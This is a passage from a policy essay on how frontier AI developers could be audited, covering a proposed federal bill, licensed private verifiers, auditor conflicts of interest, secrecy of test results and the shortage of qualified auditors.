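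The government also has its own interests. It may want to use a model for offensive hacking, or to punish a company that refuses. In June, officials restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 without giving details of the danger that led them to do so, which explains a safeguard in the federal bill Anthropic has drafted. Only the Commerce Department could try to stop a model, and only by asking a federal judge. It would have to show a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Requiring a judge's approval protects well against arbitrary orders, but the thresholds are so high that the government could not stop a model that helped criminals steal $500 million.

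### Private verifiers with a licence

The FRONTIER Act would leave most of the checking to private organisations licensed by the Commerce Department as verifiers. Each of the largest developers would have to retain one. The verifier would see unredacted documents and continuously assess whether the developer's governance, monitoring and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, would report each year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the developers.

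Licensing keeps out incompetent verifiers, but a developer can still choose the most lenient competent one. This problem is worse than in finance because there are so few developers. Suppose six developers each pay $10 million a year, and three verifiers share the work equally. Each verifier would have two clients, and could lose half its income by upsetting one. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the developers, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

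Newsom's panel suggested that California consider having state officials assign the auditors. A two-year experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence for this. Economists including Esther Duflo compared factories that chose and paid their own auditors with factories whose auditors were assigned at random and paid from a common fund. Other inspectors also repeated some of the measurements. Auditors chosen by the factories tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Under the new system, auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, and measuring emissions is easier than judging a developer's safeguards, but auditors chosen and paid by AI developers have the same conflict of interest.

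Random assignment can also replace a verifier that knows a developer's systems well with one that doesn't, so the developer has to explain them again. Assigning verifiers for two or three years at a time would make this happen less often.

The industry could also set up its own private regulator. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported in July that AI companies and the administration might soon agree on one resembling FINRA, a private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Such a body could hire faster than a government agency and would know the industry. But it would depend on the companies it regulates, so a government agency would need the power to reject its rules and to act when the private body doesn't.

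### Auditors whom the company hires

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to choose and pay an outside auditor, as the September accord seems to allow. This needs no new law, and most outside checks of AI models already work this way. But the developer has a great deal of influence over what the auditor examines, when she examines it, and what she may publish. In a letter to the Senate, dozens of organisations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), complained that companies disclose only what they choose to when transparency is voluntary, and called for mandatory, independent audits.

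Brundage and colleagues accept that private companies would do the auditing but want to limit the developer's influence over them. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so a developer couldn't reward a lenient auditor with a better contract. People would have to wait before moving between auditors and developers. An "auditor of auditors" would check the auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation. American accounting has had such a body since the early 2000s. It was created after the collapse of Enron, whose auditor had approved its accounts while also earning large fees from it for other work.

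They also suggest that governments could make companies want audits by buying AI only from audited developers and requiring developers to insure against AI-related harm. An insurer that has to pay for damage has a reason to find out whether anyone reads the alerts. But if no insurer will cover a very large attack, insurers have little financial reason to check for risks of damage beyond the policy limit.

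### If the results stay secret

An auditor who publishes exactly which attacks a monitor misses helps attackers, but if she publishes nothing, customers and voters have to trust her as they previously trusted the developer. Critics compare the White House's unpublished tests to approving medicines by a secret method. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* replies that there isn't much to hide yet, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. On this view, the tests mainly give the government early warning of new hacking abilities, and it has good reason to keep that information private.

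That may justify keeping some results secret, but it is a weak reason for hiding whether a company took part. Brundage and colleagues suggest a full report for the board and, in some cases, regulators, with a shorter version for the public. For customer monitoring, the public version could give the share of simulated attackers that reviewers caught and how long that took, without revealing how the detection works.

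Regulators can also share confidential reports with each other. New York will receive safety reports from developers. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests passing them to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. A small state could then learn about a danger without building its own AI agency.

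### Too few people who can do the work

Every design needs people who understand both AI models and the harm they can cause, and the developers pay these people very well. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government should do the checking itself at first and gradually pass it to approved private firms if a healthy market develops, while always keeping the power to act if those firms fail. Semafor's article points out that most of the knowledge is in the private sector, which favours starting with private firms. The same few specialists would probably do much of the work either way, as government employees or contractors.

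Brundage and colleagues suggest that small auditors form consortia, so that one can test the classifiers while another examines security. They also want different levels of accreditation. This matters for Illinois, where developers will need auditors by 2028. Developers may find no one to hire if the state accepts only firms that can do every part of an audit, but accepting anyone may turn the audits into a formality.

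Auditing how a developer monitors its customers takes fewer rare skills than judging whether a model could help make a pathogen. An experienced bank auditor could compare the number of requests sold with the number recorded, measure how long alerts went unreviewed, and find out who reversed a suspension. She would need a specialist mainly to design simulated attacks. Governments could therefore require these audits first.

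She would still have trouble with customers who keep their own records, as under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, because she has no automatic right to open a flagged conversation. Developers could require these customers to let an independent auditor with suitable clearance read a small random sample. Customers who won't let the developer's staff read their data might accept an outsider, especially since many already open their accounts to financial auditors.
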